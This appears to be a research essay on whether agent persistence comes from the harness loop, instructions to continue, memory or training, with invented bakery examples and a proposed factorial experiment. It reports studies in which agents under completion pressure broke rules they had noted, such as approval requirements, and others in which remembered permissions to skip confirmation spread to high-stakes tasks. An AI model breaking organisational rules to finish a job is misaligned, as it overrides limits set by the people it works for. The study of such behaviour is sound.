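A sceptic could reply that the agent is just obeying a line of text. The researchers could test this by blocking the usual way of obeying it, for example by having the mill stop reading e-mail. An agent that only reacts to the line might keep sending friendly e-mails, while one that pursues good relations would notice that they weren't working and try something else, such as a phone call or a visit from the baker. The researchers could also let the copies without the line run for another month to see whether they wrote it again, as they probably would if it reflected a tendency in the weights.

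The number of separate histories matters more than the number of repeats. If researchers run each of 20 histories five times, they have 100 runs, but runs from the same file tend to resemble each other. With m runs per history and a correlation of ρ between them, the runs are worth only

100 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 33. Three histories with five runs each, as in the island study's erasures, would be worth about five by the same formula.

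Cost should not be a serious obstacle. The island researchers estimate that all their study's model calls, including dozens of runs of up to 30 hours, cost about $8,000.

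## Whether the loop, the instruction to continue or the training makes agents persist

The agents on the simulated island worked for thirty hours, but whenever one stopped, the harness sent it a message to continue. They may have kept working just because they got extra turns, or because the message instructed them to. Training may also have left the model inclined to keep working whenever it can.

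Commercial products tend to combine the loop, the instruction to continue and the training. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's persistent mode for Codex, the agent would keep working until somebody put it to sleep. If such an agent works through the night, that alone doesn't show which of the three is responsible. The cause matters to anyone who wants the agent to stop more readily, because a developer can delete an instruction in a minute or limit a loop to twenty turns, but a tendency in the weights will be present in every harness that uses the model.

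### Jobs that an agent cannot finish within the rules

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating the loop from the instruction. It uses 97 workplace scenarios set in seven invented organisations. In each one, a user hands over an everyday job and leaves, and the agent can't complete the job without breaking a rule. For example, a payment may need two signatures but have only one. The people who could approve an exception are away, and the agent has no way to ask them. To comply, it has to do what it can, stop and report what is left.

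The rule appears either in an internal document that the task points to or in the user's own request, and the rest of the scenario stays the same. Another version of each job has no rule, to show whether agents are too cautious to act even without one.

Lee and colleagues ran each job that had a rule both with and without completion pressure, which they call persistence. In the runs without pressure, the agent got only the task, and the run ended when the agent stopped. In the runs with pressure, the harness included its standard instructions to work until the job is complete, and the user's message ended with a sentence telling the agent to see the job through. If the agent still stopped early, the harness prompted it up to six more times to reread the request and keep going. Each of these prompts began with a notice that it did not come from the user, so that the agent would not mistake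 it for permission.

Each of twelve open models was run 1,164 times, for a total of 13,968 runs. A program checked whether the protected item had changed, so the scores did not depend on how anyone interpreted what the agent wrote.

Completion pressure raised the average violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% for rules in documents, and from 4.7% to 8.5% for rules the user had stated. The rate went up in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and the change was statistically significant in 14.

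The agents had rarely overlooked the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before it first used one of the organisation's work tools. An AI judge read a sample of 98 of these violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before acting. Agents in the earlier compaction experiments broke rules that had dropped out of their context, whereas these agents had the rule in context and gave more weight to finishing the task.

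Where the rule appeared affected violations more than the pressure did. Under pressure, moving a rule from the document to the user's request cut violations from 43.6% to 8.5%, while removing the pressure instead cut them only to 32.2%. This fits the deflationary view that a model gives special weight to its instructions because training taught it to. It also suggests that a baker who wants an agent to respect a spending limit should put the limit in the standing instruction rather than rely on the agent to find it in the shop's accounting manual.

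### Restarting an agent without telling it to continue

In 439 matched pairs of runs, the agent broke the rule with completion pressure but not without it. In half of these pairs, it broke the rule before receiving any re-prompt. Lee and colleagues conclude that re-prompts account for at most half of the added violations and that the initial instructions account for the rest.

That division is only approximate, because each model did each task once per condition. The published rates imply that in about 83 other pairs, the agent broke the rule only when it was under no pressure, presumably by chance. If chance also produced about 83 pairs in which the agent broke the rule only under pressure, and those violations came early in the run, the opening instructions would account for about 136 of the extra violations and the re-prompts for up to 220. Models also differed a lot. With rules in documents,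 DeepSeek V4 Pro had received a re-prompt in 15 of the 19 pairs where it broke the rule only under pressure. With rules from the user, Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next had received one in only 2 of 13.

A re-prompt gives the agent both another turn and an instruction to continue. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues repeated half of the tasks without the completion instructions at the start and with a restart message that contained only a notice that it was automatic. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violation rates did not differ significantly from those without pressure. The exception was gpt-oss-120b with rules in documents, whose violation rate rose from 62.9% to 75.3%, but chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 comparisons.

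With only 97 pairs in each comparison, a real difference could fail to reach significance, but the average effect was also tiny. Over the twelve models, the bare restart added about 1.2 percentage points for rules in documents and 0.2 for rules from the user, while full completion pressure added 11.4 and 3.8. The amount of work agents did shows the same contrast.

| Median per run | No pressure | Bare restart | Completion pressure |
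|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 18 | 25 | 40 |
| Tool calls | 22 | 24 | 41 |
| Output tokens | 5,700 | 6,800 | 16,000 |

The restarted agents made more model calls but hardly any more tool calls, so they probably used most of their extra turns to repeat that they had stopped. Agents that were also told to finish did nearly twice as much work. For these models, the instruction seems to matter much more than the extra turns.

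The loop could still matter, because every condition had one. Even without pressure, the typical agent used tools 22 times before it stopped. In the versions with no rule, where nothing told the agents to keep going, they still carried out the action in about 88% of runs. An ordinary request in an ordinary loop is apparently enough to get an agent through a job of this size, and the instruction to continue matters when the agent meets an obstacle.

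The loop and the instruction may also strengthen each other. Lee and colleagues never combined the completion instructions at the start with bare restarts. An agent given both might keep working because each restart would return it to the instruction not to stop. Extra turns would then make agents much more persistent, but only those instructed to continue.

The instruction might also give an agent a slightly different goal rather than make it pursue the same goal more strongly. Someone who asks for ten invoices to be paid might be content with nine, but adding that the job must not be left unfinished rules that out. In cybernetic terms, the added sentence may raise the reference value without changing how hard the system works to reach it.

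Other studies also suggest that a loop does not by itself make an agent finish a task. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure whether agents keep working until an outside check confirms that they have collected enough distinct items. Agents can take many sensible steps and still fail, for example because they submit duplicates or wrongly report that they have finished. An agent asked for quotes from 30 mills might report that it is done when it has only 24, two of them from the same mill.

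Effort also does not necessarily increase during a run. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, agents took on average 4.3 fewer steps per user request late in a task than early on. They increasingly relied on code and results they had already produced. Some of this reuse is sensible, but the agents also checked less, which can leave early mistakes in place.

### The same pressure on different models

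All twelve models in Unfinished-Bench ran in the same harness and got the same re-prompts, but their violation rates under pressure ranged from 1% to nearly 90%.

| Model | Document rules broken, without → with pressure | Median tool calls, without → with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% → 89.7% | 14 → 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% → 80.9% | 15 → 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% → 14.4% | 31 → 56.5 |
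| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1% → 1.5% | 31 → 51 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% → 1.0% | 30 → 65 |

GLM 5.3 did more than twice as much work under pressure and still broke a document rule in only 2 of 194 runs. So an instruction to continue can make an agent try much harder without making it break the rules. What an agent does when it has no permitted options left seems to depend mainly on the model, and so presumably on its training. But the models also differ in size and design, and Lee and colleagues did not compare two versions of one model, so they can't tell which part of the training is responsible.

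The instruction may add violations mostly by prolonging the run. Suppose that each tool call carries the same small risk of a violation. If an agent breaks the rule in a share v of runs with n tool calls, then with m tool calls it should do so in a share

1 − (1 − v)^(m/n).

For Gemma 4 31B, which made twice as many calls under pressure, this gives 1 − 0.34² ≈ 88% (actually 81%). It gives 82% for gpt-oss-120b (actually 90%) and 10% for DeepSeek V4 Pro (actually 14%). These estimates are crude because they use medians that cover both positions of the rule, and because an agent that keeps refusing also makes extra calls as the harness re-prompts it. Still, they are close enough to the actual rates that these agents need not have become much bolder at each step.

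OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar effect of training. A model trained for long tasks was more useful because it kept going, but it also had more chances to take unwanted actions.

Lee and colleagues used a single harness, Hermes Agent, and tested no proprietary models and none trained for long runs. Their finding that bare restarts do little may therefore not hold for the models that companies are most likely to leave running for weeks. A model that has learned to continue without being told might use every extra turn, and so might a reward-seeking model that has learned that graders reward finished work. For either kind of model, the loop would matter more than it did in this study, and deleting the instruction to continue would matter less.

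### Training on sequences of tasks

Developers commonly train and test agents on separate tasks, with a clean environment for each. An always-on agent has to work among the files, messages and mistakes left over from earlier tasks. In *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences* (2026), Romain Froger and colleagues studied how this affects agents. According to Voss's *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026), they turned two existing benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and Gaia2, into sequences in which everything carries over from one task to the next. SWE-Bench Pro consists of programming tasks, while Gaia2 has agents do tasks in a simulated consumer environment that changes as they work. Even with separate tasks, the best overall score on Gaia2 that Froger reports in *Gaia2* for a single attempt was 42%, by GPT-5.

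Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in sequences of tasks. Froger and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to whole sequences, so that a model could learn how its earlier actions affect later tasks. According to Voss, this training made agents more reliable in continuous operation, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task without further training. Voss gives no figures for the improvement.

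*CRONOS* (2026) made a similar comparison with robots. It fine-tuned models that control robot arms, either in short episodes with a reset after each or in longer stretches without resets. The robots then had to do four tasks in a row. Success rates on the first task were about the same for both kinds of training. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time when trained without resets and 26% when trained with them. Another model succeeded 33% of the time without resets and 18% with them. By the fourth task, the first model's success rate was nearly twice as high after training without resets as after training with them, and the second model's was three times as high.

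The equal results on the first task suggest that this training made the robots better at starting from whatever state the previous task had left behind, rather than better at tasks in general. Language model agents could benefit from the same skill. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tested three agents on programming and command-line tasks they had once solved from a clean start. The agents failed 62% to 81% of the time when they inherited earlier work. Some of those failures would also have occurred from a second clean start, because an agent that solves a task once may have been lucky.

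If sequential training mostly teaches agents to handle what earlier tasks left behind, then it improves an ability, as a memory file does, and need not make them try harder. A bakery agent that understands its own half-finished orders will continue them the next morning, while one that can't make sense of them may start again or give up.

Training also affects how much an agent benefits from its memory. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a study by the company Engram, used reinforcement learning to teach models to make good use of a fixed set of good notes. Their accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points. Yanxi Chen and six co-authors (2026) train models on long series that alternate between solving tasks and updating the agent's record of its environment. *Agents Learn Their Runtime* (2026) concludes that an agent's training data should treat saved program state the same way as the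 software the agent will later run in, to avoid errors and wasted work. If these findings are right, an effect of memory measured in one model may not hold for a model trained differently.

### A comparison that nobody has published

No study has yet varied the loop, the instruction, the memory and the training independently, though several have built parts of such an experiment. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) compares agents that start afresh each time, agents with a frozen saved state and agents that keep updating theirs. The saved state can include memory, prompts and skills. The frozen score minus the fresh score gives the value of having a saved state, and the updating score minus the frozen score gives the value of continuing to change it. The study used three models but does not treat the differences between them as controlled comparisons.

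*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) changes the model partway through a series of linked sessions but keeps the session history, which can help separate habits that come from the model's weights from those that come from the history. The harness in the Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) could supply the loop without pressure to finish a task. Its agent runs continuously, works on whatever it finds interesting and has no checklist unless it writes one. A message from a person enters the agent's continuous stream of thought like any other observation.

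A full comparison would have 16 conditions, because each of the four factors has two settings. In the bakery, the researchers could use two versions of one model, from before and after reinforcement learning on long tasks. When the agent stops, the harness would either end the run or restart the agent with a bare notice. The prompt would either include or omit an instruction to finish the job. The harness would either keep the memory file or wipe it every night. All the agents would have the same maximum number of tool calls, because otherwise the restarted ones would have more opportunities to act.

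The task could be to get flour by Friday when the usual mill doesn't answer. Researchers would count how many other ways of getting it the agent tries and check whether it resumes the job the next morning. They should also have the baker cancel the order halfway through, since an agent that works hard is much less worrying if it stops when told.

Changing the factors together matters because the effect of one may depend on another. These invented figures show the share of runs in which the agent is still looking for flour after the third setback.

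| | No instruction to continue | Instruction to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Before long-task training | 20% | 60% |
| After long-task training | 70% | 75% |

The instruction to continue adds 40 points for the first model and 5 for the second, so the average of 22.5 is far from both. With results like these, training would already produce most of the persistence that the instruction adds in the first model, and deleting the instruction would do little to make the trained agent give up sooner.

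The experiment would not have to be enormous. With 100 runs in each of the 16 conditions, every cell of this small table would contain 400 runs, once the researchers had averaged over the loop and the memory. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is then at most

√(4 × 0.25 / 400) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a difference as large as the invented one of 35. The total of 1,600 runs is about a ninth of what Lee and colleagues carried out, although runs of several simulated days would each cost more.

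It would be harder to separate the effects of the instruction and the memory, because an agent told to keep going may write this down and read it again after the developer has deleted the original sentence. In *The Memory Trap*, Lampinen (2026) found something similar. Users asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, and agents with memory later skipped it on high-stakes simulated tasks. Researchers would therefore have to let the memory files form before introducing the instruction, or search the files for copies of it.
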